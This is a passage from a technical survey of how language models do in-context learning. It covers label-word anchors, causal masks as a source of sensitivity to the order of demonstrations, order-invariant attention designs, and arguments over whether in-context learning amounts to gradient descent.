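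Sun and colleagues also found that in the shallow layers each label word mainly gathered information from the input of its own demonstration. Blocking this flow lowered accuracy to 55–67% in the same four models, whereas accuracy was 81–97% with random blocking.

### How much the label positions hold

If label words store the demonstrations, the model should not need most of the other tokens. Wang and colleagues computed the vectors for the demonstrations once, kept only those at label words and template words, and let the query attend to these. GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%, though GPT2-XL's fell from 51.9% to 45.0%. When they kept the vectors at random words in place of those at label words, accuracy was 31.5% for GPT-J and 40.0% for GPT2-XL.

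However, other positions were useful too. The best of 20 random sets of words preserved 52.3% of GPT-J's original answers. The label vectors were also not enough by themselves, because without the template words, the model preferred common words such as "the" to any label.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, tested whether label positions store a rule that a single demonstration can't convey. LLaMA-7B had to label strings 1 if they had more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The researchers copied the vectors at the label positions from a run with correct demonstrations into a run whose demonstrations had random labels. For strings made of the letters a and b, this gave 66% accuracy, compared with 78% for the correct demonstrations and 50% by chance. Copying only the vector at the final position gave 57%. The label positions therefore held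 a good part of the rule, spread over several demonstrations.

Reading from label words can also override what a model learned in training. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", and then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. At most 12% of the answers were "dog", compared with 51–86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels. With five different nonsense words as labels, four models assigned 42–67% of their probability to those words and less than 0.2% to "dog". This fits the anchor hypothesis, since the prompt contains no "dog" label to read.

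Liu argues that the hypothesis misses a later stage, in which the model discards a correct answer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed "dog" ahead of "cat" in nearly every case at layers 9 to 11, but the lead had disappeared by layer 14. However, Liu's main accuracy measure covers only descriptions of dogs, so the result would look the same if the lens at those layers favoured "dog" whatever the description.

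### Attention to anchors as logistic regression

Wang and colleagues also treated the attention on label words as a classifier. Suppose the probability of label $i$ is roughly the attention that its label word gets from the final position:

$$\Pr(Y=i\mid x)\approx A(T,p_i)=\frac{\exp(q_T\cdot k_{p_i}/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_s\exp(q_T\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_k})} .$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so it cancels when one label is compared with the last label, $C$:

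$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=i\mid x)}{\Pr(Y=C\mid x)}\approx\frac{q_T\cdot(k_{p_i}-k_{p_C})}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\beta_i\cdot\hat x,\qquad \beta_i=k_{p_i}-k_{p_C},\quad \hat x=\frac{q_T}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

This has the form of logistic regression, a classifier that computes log-odds as a weighted sum of features. The query vector supplies the features, and the key vectors at the label words supply the weights. Ordinary logistic regression learns its weights in training, but here the model computes them from the demonstrations as it reads the prompt.

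The formula also suggests that the model is more likely to confuse two classes when their label words have similar key vectors, because $\beta_i$ is then small and the head can hardly separate them. On TREC, the distances between key vectors correctly predicted that GPT2-XL would confuse "Description" and "Entity" most.

Ordinary logistic regression also has an intercept, a constant that shifts the log-odds whatever the input. Anchor re-weighting adds one by multiplying the attention on each label word:

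$$\hat A(T,p_i)=e^{b_i}A(T,p_i),$$

which adds $b_i-b_C$ to the log-odds. Each head in each layer has its own $b_i$ for every label. Wang and colleagues trained these numbers by gradient descent on four extra labelled examples per class, while the model's weights stayed fixed. One baseline used the same single demonstration per class without the extra examples. The other put the extra examples into the prompt as further demonstrations.

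| GPT2-XL accuracy (%) | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.3 | 57.6 | 73.3 | 15.4 | 51.9 |
| Five per class (three for AGNews) | 64.8 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 46.9 |
| One per class, re-weighted | 90.1 | 60.9 | 81.9 | 41.6 | 68.6 |

The average gain over the one-demonstration baseline was 16.7 percentage points, but it varied across datasets. On TREC, re-weighting beat putting the extra examples in the prompt by only half a point. The large gain on SST-2 resembles what Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, where moving the decision threshold raised accuracy on one prompt to 94%. In both cases, the model distinguished good reviews from bad ones much better than its answers suggested.

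The gain is only moderate evidence for the anchor hypothesis. Re-weighting is the only method in the table that trains on the extra examples, and a correction trained elsewhere in the network might have helped as much. Each head also has its own offsets, so training can reduce the influence of unhelpful heads as well as do what a single added intercept would.

### What anchors imply for order

In the logistic-regression formula, position can act as an intercept. Suppose a head's attention score for a label word includes a fixed bonus $c_s$ for standing in slot $s$ of the prompt. With two demonstrations, and with "Positive" in slot $s$ and "Negative" in slot $s'$, the log-odds become

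$$\beta\cdot\hat x+c_s-c_{s'} .$$

If the later slot has a bonus of 0.5, a review whose content gives 0.8 in favour of "Positive" ends up at 1.3 when the Positive demonstration comes last and 0.3 when it comes first, so the head favours "Positive" either way. A review with only 0.3 in its favour ends up at 0.8 or −0.2, so the label the head favours depends on the order. Anything that moves attention between label positions would have this effect, whether it comes from the position encoding or from another bias toward early or late tokens.

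A second effect of order would be harder to correct. The key vectors at the label words depend on the information those words have gathered, and a label word late in the prompt may have gathered some from earlier demonstrations. Reordering would then change $\beta$ itself, and the change would affect some queries more than others. This may be why Lu and colleagues still found high variance between orders after calibration.

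Wang and colleagues did not test either effect, because they never permuted the demonstrations. Their AUC measure doesn't help, because they chose it partly to ignore constant factors in the attention to a label, and a fixed positional bonus works much like such a factor. The re-weighting experiment can't isolate position either, because they trained the offsets on one fixed arrangement of demonstrations per random seed. An offset could therefore correct a bias toward the word "Positive" or toward the slot it occupied.

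Zheng and colleagues came closer to measuring the role of position. In a middle layer of LLaMA-7B, they compared the saliency of the label positions from the first demonstration to the last. Saliency rose steadily toward the end of the prompt when the task was to name a country's capital, but not when it was to label strings by length. Since the model was the same in both tasks, its position encoding alone can't explain the rise.

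### The token before the label

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divide the process into three steps:

1. The model encodes each input text at the token just before the label, such as the colon in "sentiment:".
2. Attention copies this encoding into the label word, which then holds both the text and the label.
3. The colon after the query attends to label words whose stored text resembles the query, and copies their labels.

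They compared the vectors at different tokens with sentence embeddings from a separate model, mainly in Llama-3-70B. The colon's vector matched the embeddings best, and the label word's vector represented the text less well. The demonstration's content may therefore reach the colon first and the label afterward. The separator would then help encode the demonstration, which is consistent with what Bai and colleagues found when they hid the template tokens. On SST-2, replacing the colons with "@" left accuracy almost unchanged at 91.4%, but replacing them with "hello" reduced it to 78.9%.

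Cho and colleagues also offer an explanation of recency bias. The vectors at two colons were more alike when the colons were close together in the prompt, even if the texts before them were different. A label word near the query would then hold a vector that resembles the query's because of its position as well as its content, and would attract extra attention. They measured the similarity but did not test whether changing it would reduce the bias. They attribute majority-label bias to heads that attend to labels regardless of class, which will promote whichever label occurs most often. More than half of the heads that attended strongly to label words did not favour the right class.

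Cutting each connection in all layers of Llama-3-8B reduced accuracy by very different amounts. Accuracy with four demonstrations was 68.6%. It fell by 30.6 points when the colons could not attend to the demonstration texts, but by only 3.4 when the labels could not attend to the colons. Stopping the final colon from attending to the labels lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, while removing the demonstrations lowered it by 17.9. Some of the benefit of the demonstrations must therefore reach the answer without passing directly from the labels to the final position.

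### Demonstrations that inform one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the anchor route alone is enough for in-context learning in Gemma-2 2B. They allowed information to flow only from each demonstration's input to its answer, and from the answers and the query to the final position. For every other link between positions, they replaced the keys and values with those from a prompt of random words in the same layout, so no information could pass between demonstrations. They then restored the links from each input to the next input and from each answer to the next answer.

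| Accuracy with ten demonstrations | Full model | Demonstrations kept separate | Links between neighbours restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Capitalising a word | 99% | 55% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |

With only the anchor route, the model lost about half of its accuracy on two of the five tasks. The model evidently works in two stages. In the lower layers, demonstrations take in information from earlier ones, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. In the middle and upper layers, the final position pools the results. The strongest function-vector heads for each task, the kind Yin and Steinhardt studied, acted mostly on the links from the answers to the final position. Even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 needed the first stage. Its accuracy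 on the capitalisation task fell from 100% to 34% when information could not pass between demonstrations.

Bakalova and colleagues selectively replaced the information on the links to find out what they carry. The links between inputs carried the type of input, such as country, but not which countries had appeared. The links between answers likewise carried the type of answer, and sometimes the task.

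Another of their experiments limits how far attention can be interpreted as a classifier. They replaced the key vectors at the answers, or the query vector at the final position, with vectors from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed in any of the five tasks, so the model did not need to attend most to the demonstrations that resembled the query. The value vectors carried the task information.

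This need not contradict the swapping experiment by Sun and colleagues. In classification, the demonstrations carry conflicting labels, such as "foo" and "bar", so the output depends on which ones a head attends to. Every country–capital pair demonstrates the same task, so a head can attend to any of them. Shifting attention from one demonstration to another should therefore matter most in classification. In the other tasks, order would have to act mainly through contextualization.

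Contextualization became more important when some demonstrations were ambiguous. Verbs such as "put" have the same present and past form, so a pair like "put, put" could be an example of either copying or changing tense. With seven such pairs among ten demonstrations, the full model got 95% right, but a version that processed the demonstrations separately got 56%. Adding a larger set of links between demonstrations raised this to 90%. Bakalova and colleagues then replaced what the final position read from the three clear pairs with vectors from a prompt in which every pair was clear. Accuracy fell to 46%, even though the replacements came from valid examples of the right task. Apparently, the ambiguous pairs had changed how the model represented the clear ones, allowing the clear ones to outweigh the pull toward copying.

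A clear pair can be influenced only by the pairs before it. If it comes first, no ambiguous pair can influence it, so accuracy on these prompts may depend on where the clear pairs are placed. Bakalova and colleagues placed the ambiguous pairs at random and did not compare placements.

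## The causal mask as a structural source of order dependence (2023–2025)

Bakalova and colleagues found that information passes between demonstrations in Gemma-2. The causal mask allows it to pass only from earlier demonstrations to later ones, so moving a demonstration changes what its vectors can contain, even in a network without position encodings.

### One masked layer ignores order, but two need not

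Suppose a prompt has two demonstrations, A and B, followed by a query Q, each a single token. A single attention layer without position encodings gives the same output at Q whether A or B comes first, because Q attends to the same three starting vectors. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, points out that this holds for any number of earlier tokens, in any order.

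A second layer can make order matter. In a simplified example, each vector is one number that measures support for "Positive", starting at 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for Q. Each token attends equally to every token the mask allows. The first layer multiplies the average by a learned number $c$ and adds the result to the residual stream, and the second layer adds the average unchanged.

| | Order A, B, Q | Order B, A, Q |
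|---|---|---|
| A after the first layer | $1+c$ | $1$ |
| B after the first layer | $-1$ | $-1-c$ |
| Q after the first layer | $0$ | $0$ |
| Q after the second layer | $c/3$ | $-c/3$ |

The first demonstration can attend only to itself, so it receives its own content at full weight. The second averages over both demonstrations, which cancel. After the first layer, Q holds the same value in both orders, but the vectors it attends to in the second layer differ. If $c$ is 1, Q moves toward the label of the first demonstration. If $c$ is −1, it moves toward the label of the last, and if $c$ is 0, order has no effect. Without the mask, every token would average over all three, and Q would stay at 0 in both orders.

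Irie shows that in longer texts, swapping just the first two tokens changes the set of vectors available at every later position in the second layer. Using only one layer doesn't solve the problem, because one layer without position encodings can't tell which label belongs to which review. If "foo" and "bar" traded places between the two reviews, the prompt would still contain the same tokens, so the final token would get the same result. To connect a label with its text, the network has to mix information between tokens before the final token collects it, and under a causal mask this mixing can also carry information about order.

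Language models make use of this. Irie recalls that models with 12 to 42 layers worked well without position encodings as early as 2019. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that a probe, a small predictor trained on a model's internal vectors, could estimate a token's position in such a model, and that this information appeared within the first few layers. The paper proposes that the model learns to estimate how many tokens each position can attend to. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, so if that token is recognisable, the head's output reveals the position.

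*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the effect to the similarity of nearby tokens' vectors. When attention is spread evenly, for example, the tokens at positions 100 and 101 have similar vectors because they average over almost the same text. This similarity could also contribute to recency bias, which Cho and colleagues linked to the similarity of neighbouring colons.

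### Causal and prefix models compared

If the mask matters in practice, models without one inside the prompt should be less sensitive to order. Prefix language models are of this kind. They use full attention within the prompt, so every demonstration can attend to every other, and they apply a causal mask only to the text they generate. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, gave three prefix models and four causal models ten demonstrations per query and tried 20 random orders for each. They took the answer that most orders produced. Among the queries where this majority answer was right, they counted those that at least one order got wrong:

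| Model | Film reviews with five labels (SST-5) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3B (prefix) | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Flan-T5, 11B (prefix) | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Flan-UL2, 20B (prefix) | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-2-chat, 7B (causal) | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, 13B (causal) | 58.4% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna, 7B (causal) | 44.9% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna, 13B (causal) | 54.1% | 18.3% |

With four demonstrations in all 24 orders, the gap on SST-5 was just as wide. The prefix models were at 2.5–16.9% and the causal models at 35.3–62.3%.

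The comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, because the Flan models also differ from the others in pretraining, instruction tuning and position encoding. A model can also look stable across orders because it gives nearly every query the same answer. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was the least sensitive model on SST-5, but its majority answers were right only 36.4% of the time, against 48–50% for the causal models. The MMLU results are better evidence, since the two groups had similar accuracy there and the causal models were still about twice as sensitive.

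Xiang and colleagues also measured how much a demonstration's vectors change when it moves. They moved one demonstration back step by step from first place, keeping the others in the same relative order. At each place, they recorded the last-layer vectors of one of its tokens (for Flan-T5, from the last encoder layer) and compared them across places. In the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, the similarity between any two places was usually above 0.90. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, it fell as low as 0.55, and the vector from first place differed most from the rest. This is the pattern expected from the mask argument, because first place is the only position where a demonstration has no others to draw on.

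The prefix models remained sensitive to order even with full attention, which is unsurprising because their position encodings still distinguish between positions. *Where to Place the Query?* (2026) likewise describes a positional bias in the in-context learning of diffusion language models, which have no causal mask.

### Prompts that share a first or last demonstration

In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) put the same five demonstrations in all 120 orders before the same query. For each order, they took the last layer's vector at the last token, from which the model produces its answer, and compared the 120 vectors. The vectors formed clusters in models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and in tasks from sentiment classification to reversing strings of letters. Vectors tended to lie close together when their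 prompts shared the first demonstration and, to a lesser extent, when they shared the last.

To measure this, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the vectors into 20 groups, the number of possible combinations of a first and a last demonstration. For each position in the prompt, they recorded how often the most common demonstration at that position appeared there within each group. Even random groups would score well above one fifth, because an average group has six orders of the five demonstrations, so at least one demonstration must appear twice at any given position. But random grouping would not favour the two ends, and the scores formed a U-shaped curve across the five positions, with the highest value at the first.

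A second measurement gave the same shape. For 50 prompts, Pham and colleagues computed how strongly the final vector responds to a small change in each input token, using the norm of the derivative

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial x_{\text{last}}}{\partial x_i(0)}\right\rVert ,$$

where $x_i(0)$ is the starting vector of token $i$ and $x_{\text{last}}$ the final vector. They left out the last token itself and averaged the norms over each tenth of the prompt. The response was strongest at the beginning, weaker in the middle and strong again near the end. As the number of demonstrations grew, the beginning lost some of its lead over the end.

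The norm measures how far the final vector moves but not in which direction, so neither curve can show a push toward a particular label. Much of the movement may not affect the label words. A strong response to the first demonstration is therefore compatible with the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

If the first demonstration largely determines the answer, a search for a good prompt should need only one order for each possible first demonstration. Pham and colleagues tested this by choosing four demonstrations from six, which allows 360 ordered prompts. In each search, they used the prompt on which the model was most confident. With Qwen-2.5-14B, average accuracy over six tasks was 85.0% for a random prompt, 88.3% for a search over all 360 prompts and 89.6% for a search over six prompts, one per first demonstration. For Phi-2, the figures were 58.3%, 66.6% and 64.6%.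 The six-prompt search beat a random prompt with both models, but they did not compare it with a search over six random prompts, which might have done equally well because it also selects the most confident of six.

Pham and colleagues then trained small 12-layer transformers on Wikipedia text, with and without the mask and with and without position encodings. They repeated the derivative measurement on 100 sequences of 50 to 100 random words. The beginning of the sequence had a markedly stronger influence only when the network had a causal mask. The result for the end was less clear. Without a mask, the end kept a strong influence under sinusoidal position encodings, a fixed pattern of waves added to the token vectors, but not under rotary or learned ones.

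These networks differ only in the parts under study, which makes this a cleaner comparison than Flan-T5 against Llama. However, all the networks were trained on next-token prediction, and an unmasked network can attend directly to the token it is supposed to predict. Pham and colleagues describe no step to prevent this, so the unmasked networks may have learned to copy the next token instead of predicting it from context. Their weak response to the beginning could come from this copying as well as from the missing mask.

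### A theorem about the first token

To explain why the first demonstration matters so much, Pham and colleagues offer a proof about an idealised transformer. It has no MLPs, treats depth as continuous time $t$ and keeps every token's vector at length 1. Each vector moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=P_{x_i}\Bigl(\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,V x_j\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights, $V$ is the value matrix, and $P_{x_i}$ removes the part of the update that points along $x_i$, which would change its length. Their Proposition 4.1 makes three assumptions:

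- $V$ is the identity matrix, so attention passes on vectors as they are.
- All starting vectors lie in one hemisphere, meaning that some direction $w$ has a positive dot product with each of them.
- The depth is unlimited.

Under these assumptions, two prompts with the same first token end with all their vectors at the same point, even if the rest of the text is different. This is because the mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so its vector follows the same path in both prompts, and all the other vectors in each prompt converge to the same point as the first.

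With $V$ equal to the identity, the first vector doesn't move, because its whole update points along itself. The others turn toward it. If a second token always gives half its attention to the first, the angle $\theta$ between them shrinks as $\tan(\theta/2)=\tan(\theta_0/2)\,e^{-t/2}$. An angle that starts at 90 degrees falls to about 15 degrees by $t=4$.

Pham and colleagues took the convergence result from an earlier theorem about attention without a mask. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved convergence for masked attention. When the value matrix is the identity, the vectors converge to the first token's starting vector for any query and key matrices and from almost any starting point, so the hemisphere assumption is unnecessary.

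The proposition, however, concerns the first token, not the first demonstration. Most prompts begin with the same token in every order, such as "Input" in a template, the opening of an instruction, or the special start token that many models add. All orders then have the same end point, so the proposition predicts no order effect at unlimited depth. It then can't explain why two orders with the same first demonstration lie closer together than two orders with different first demonstrations. Pham and colleagues mostly used prompts without a template or instruction, so the first token usually came from the first demonstration. They correctly note that the proposition still holds when an instruction comes first, but it then applies equally to every order.

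Their own test with an instruction suggests another cause for the first demonstration's influence. On the string-reversal task, GPT-Neo scored 82.7% with the short search over first demonstrations, 83.8% with the full search and 67.2% with random prompts. If the short search succeeds because the first demonstration matters, then that demonstration matters even where the proposition gives it no special role.

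A network that came close to the limit would also be useless, because its answer would depend only on the first token, not on the query, so real models must stay far from it. In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 vectors had gathered into seven clusters by $t=150$ and then hardly moved until at least $t=500$. Transformers have limited depth, so such long-lived clusters are more relevant than the final state.

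The identity matrix is another strong assumption. For most other value matrices, Karagodin and colleagues can only conjecture the outcome. If $V$ has positive eigenvalues and one is larger than all the rest, they expect the vectors to end at two opposite points that depend on $V$ and not on the first token. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) examines this case further. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, they expect tokens to repel one another. Some heads in the pretrained model ALBERT have such value matrices.

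Pham and colleagues see support for the proposition in Qwen-2.5-72B, where 80–90% of the last token's attention goes to the first token in roughly the first half of the layers. But attention sinks produce the same pattern, and a head can attend to a token without moving other vectors closer to that token's vector.

### Attention patterns that ignore order

Removing both the mask and the position encodings would also erase the order of words within each sentence, which follows from the symmetry described in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (Zuo and Guerzhoy, 2024). A useful design has to preserve order within each demonstration without being affected by the order of the demonstrations.

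Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, proved that only three attention patterns between demonstrations give the same answer in every order: each demonstration attends to all demonstrations including itself, only to itself, or only to the others. They also wanted to keep an advantage of the causal mask, under which a model in training can predict every demonstration's label from what comes before it. With full attention, the model could read the label it is supposed to predict. Ruling this out leaves only the pattern in which each demonstration attends only to itself, which prevents demonstrations from exchanging the information that Gemma-2 relied on.

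The solution by Fang and colleagues, called InvICL, puts every demonstration into the input twice:

1. In the first set of copies, each demonstration attends only to itself.
2. In the second set, each demonstration attends to itself and to the first copies of all the others.
3. The query attends to the second set.

Each second copy therefore contains information from every other demonstration, regardless of which came first. Reordering the demonstrations rearranges these vectors but doesn't change them, and the query combines them in a way that doesn't depend on their order. Position numbers restart at 1 in each demonstration, and the query's numbers start after the last position of the longest demonstration.

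Fang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) for in-context learning with each pattern. They used 142 tasks, with eight demonstrations per prompt, and tested the models on tasks outside the training set. The table gives average scores over seven splits of the tasks into training and test sets.

| Attention between demonstrations | All test tasks | Test tasks from unseen domains |
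|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | 41.9% | 43.6% |
| Full attention | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| None (best of three versions) | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| InvICL | 42.4% | 48.4% |

The fine-tuning scored only the query's label, so the risk of reading a demonstration's label can't directly explain why full attention did worse. GPT-2 had been pretrained with a causal mask and may have adapted poorly to full attention. InvICL's clearest advantage was in unseen domains, but it shrank in larger models, where Fang and colleagues measured gains of 0.6 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo and 1.9 points for Pythia-2.8B. Doubling the input did not account for InvICL's advantage. On one of the seven splits, repeating every demonstration improved ordinary GPT-2 only from 43.4% to 43.8%, while InvICL reached 45.1%.

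InvICL adds a moderate amount of computation. For $n$ demonstrations, it needs $n^2+2n+1$ attention links between demonstrations and query, compared with $n^2/2+3n/2+1$ under a causal mask. With eight demonstrations, that is 81 links instead of 45. Running time was practically unchanged at 22.0 milliseconds, and memory rose by 14% when the input grew from 512 to 1,024 tokens. Repeating the demonstrations also doubles the space they take up in the context window, and an existing model needs fine-tuning before it can use the new attention pattern.

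An ablation of InvICL's two parts gives direct evidence on the mask's role. Sensitivity here is the share of predictions that change when the demonstrations are shuffled.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, ordinary positions | 43.4% | 25% |
| Causal mask, positions restart in each demonstration | 38.4% | 30% |
| InvICL mask, ordinary positions | 44.8% | 10% |
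| InvICL mask, positions restart in each demonstration | 45.1% | 0% |

Changing only the mask removed more than half of the sensitivity, while changing only the position numbers removed none. The mask was therefore the larger source in this model, and position encodings accounted for the sensitivity that remained after the mask was changed. Other models may behave differently. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that, on synthetic functions, small transformers came closer to ignoring order when all positions had identical encodings.

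### Undoing a permutation

Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* that a causal transformer can't sort its demonstrations into a standard order, such as alphabetical, using only the prompt's own positions, however many layers it has and however long it trains. If it could, it might avoid order sensitivity without any change to its architecture, because its later layers would receive the same input whatever the demonstrations' original order.

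In their task, the input consists of a permutation matrix $P$ and a list of items $Y_P=PY$ in permuted order. Somewhere in the residual stream, the network has to write the original list, $Y=P^{-1}Y_P$, with its items at consecutive positions. This should be easier than sorting demonstrations, since the permutation is given. But the vector at any position depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the list arrives as "b, a", the network must write "a" no later than the second-to-last position to leave room for "b" after it. It can't, because "a" doesn't appear in the input until the last position. Every permutation except the identity creates such a conflict for some list.

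The proof covers transformers without MLPs and with a simple positional encoding. Adding MLPs would not remove the obstacle, because they work on one position at a time. Without a causal mask, however, two layers are enough. Alur and colleagues trained such a network on lists of ten items, and its error fell to 0.00015, while the masked version stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing. Two layers are also enough if the mask is kept and blank tokens are added after the list, one for each item. These tokens can attend to the whole list, so the network can write it there in the right order.

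A few-shot prompt has some of this extra room because the query and its template words come after the demonstrations. A model also does not need a sorted copy to give the same answer in every order, as the ridge regression example shows. The theorem therefore rules out, under certain conditions, only one way of making a model's answer independent of order.

### Less order sensitivity under the same mask

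Xiang and colleagues reduced order sensitivity by training, without touching the mask. Their method adjusts a small set of additional weights in the attention layers and needs no labels for the queries. One part of the training objective makes a demonstration's vectors at early places resemble those it has in last place, where it can draw on all the others. The target vectors come from a frozen copy of the model that processes the demonstrations in reverse order. The other part presents eight orders of the same prompt and penalises differences between their final vectors $h_1,\dots,h_8$:

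$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(1-\cos(h_i,\bar h)\bigr),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the eight.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, training with the first part of the objective alone reduced the share of majority-correct queries that the model got wrong under at least one order from 56.6% to 27.1% on SST-5. Using both parts reduced it to 15.9%. On duplicate-question detection, the share fell from 74.9% to 37.1% with the first part and to 9.5% with both. Majority-vote accuracy rose slightly on both tasks, so the model was not satisfying the second part of the objective by giving every query the same answer. The improvement carried over to new demonstrations from the same dataset and partly to longer prompts. With 50 demonstrations instead of the ten used in training, the share on SST-5 fell from 64.3% to 38.5%.

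The mask therefore does not determine how large the order effect is. Even before this training, the same Llama model was sensitive on only 8.1% of majority-correct queries in the two-label SST-2, a seventh of the share on SST-5. The mask also does not determine the direction of the effect. In the two-layer example, the first label is favoured when $c$ is positive and the last when $c$ is negative. A masked transformer could also run single-example gradient descent, in which the latest demonstration can have the greatest influence.

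## Order sensitivity as a test of the gradient-descent account (2023–2026)

Xiang and colleagues' training reduced order sensitivity but did not eliminate it. Even slight sensitivity matters for the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, because a batch gradient step gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. Shen and colleagues used this difference to argue against the claim.

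Suppose an algorithm takes the demonstrations $S$, in a given order, and changes the model's weights from $\Theta_0$ to $\Theta_S$. Shen and colleagues call it equivalent to in-context learning if

$$M_{\Theta_0}(S,x)=M_{\Theta_S}(x)$$

for every set of demonstrations and every query $x$, where $M$ stands for the model's output probabilities. On the left, the original model reads the whole prompt. On the right, the changed model reads only the query. If the equation holds for two orders $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, subtracting one case from the other gives

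$$M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_A,x)-M_{\Theta_0}(\sigma_B,x)=M_{\Theta_{\sigma_A}}(x)-M_{\Theta_{\sigma_B}}(x).$$

An algorithm equivalent to the model must respond to reordering exactly as the model does. Reordering the in-context examples changes a real language model's output but not the result of batch gradient descent, so the two can't be equivalent. The same reasoning applies to the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, in which the algorithm changes only a small model inside the activations.

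### The test on LLaMA-7B

Shen and colleagues also measured order sensitivity in both in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations from AGNews in ten random orders, then fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations in the same orders and tested it on the query alone. Besides plain gradient descent, they tried stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch, and Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed the standard deviation of its probability across the ten orders, then combined the results into one score.

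In-context learning was clearly more sensitive to order than any of the three optimizers. The same difference appeared in Qwen-7B and GPT-J, and in LLaMA with batches of one, two and four demonstrations. The result for SGD and Adam matters most because both can depend on order when the batches are small.

However, fine-tuning went through the demonstrations up to 200 times, and Shen and colleagues measured its order sensitivity only every 20 passes. The sensitivity declined as training went on, as expected if the model can fit all eight labels, because later passes correct errors left by the first. A model reading a prompt goes through the demonstrations once, so a single pass of SGD would have been a closer comparison.

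The score also depends on how confident the model is. A shift of 1 nat in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but 0.99 only to 0.996. After many passes over eight examples, a fine-tuned model is probably very confident, which would hide some of its sensitivity.

Other results in the paper don't rely on order and are harder to dismiss. Shen and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens with four demonstrations, and found that two orders of the same prompt shared more of these tokens than the prompt and the fine-tuned model did. With one demonstration, where order can't vary, one of the fine-tuning variants on each dataset came close to in-context learning in accuracy, but the output distributions still differed markedly.

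They found similar gaps when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, where they guessed a small internal model might be. They couldn't try every subset of the weights, so this doesn't rule out an internal model elsewhere.

### What the argument rules out

Shen and colleagues argue against the strong hypothesis that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any model pretrained on natural data and any well-defined task. One order-sensitive model is enough to refute it. They accept that a hypothesis limited to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations might be more reasonable.

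Order sensitivity does not rule out an approximate equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent either. Models vary in how strongly they respond to order. Li and colleagues found that accuracy had a standard deviation across orders of 1.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 3.6 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), which studies text classification and linear regression, the standard deviation was about 11% of the mean loss, small enough for the method to ignore order. But an approximate claim can be tested only if its proponents say in advance how large a deviation they would accept.

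The argument doesn't apply to algorithms that are sensitive to order. Suppose a model predicts $wx$, where its single weight $w$ starts at 0. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, so each update adds $0.1\,(y-wx)\,x$ to $w$. The two examples are $A$, with $x=1$ and $y=1$, and $B$, with $x=2$ and $y=0$.

- If $A$ comes first, it raises $w$ to 0.10. The model then predicts 0.20 for $B$, and the second update subtracts 0.04, which leaves 0.06.
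- If $B$ comes first, the prediction is already correct and $w$ stays at 0. The update for $A$ then raises it to 0.10.
- A batch step that sums both gradients at $w=0$ gives 0.10 in either order.

With a step of 0.01, the two orders give 0.0096 and 0.0100. The relative difference shrinks from 40% to 4%, so a sequential learner with small steps behaves almost like a batch learner. In this account, the degree of order sensitivity is evidence about step size.

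Repeating the updates doesn't always remove the difference. No value of $w$ fits both examples here, and after many passes with a step of 0.1, $w$ settles at about 0.13 in one order and 0.22 in the other, compared with the least-squares value of 0.20.

### Online gradient descent under a causal mask

Akyürek and colleagues had shown that a masked transformer can be built to update on one demonstration at a time. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) found in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* that such behaviour can arise from a network built for batch descent. They stacked many copies of von Oswald and colleagues' linear attention layer and compared full attention within the prompt against a causal mask.

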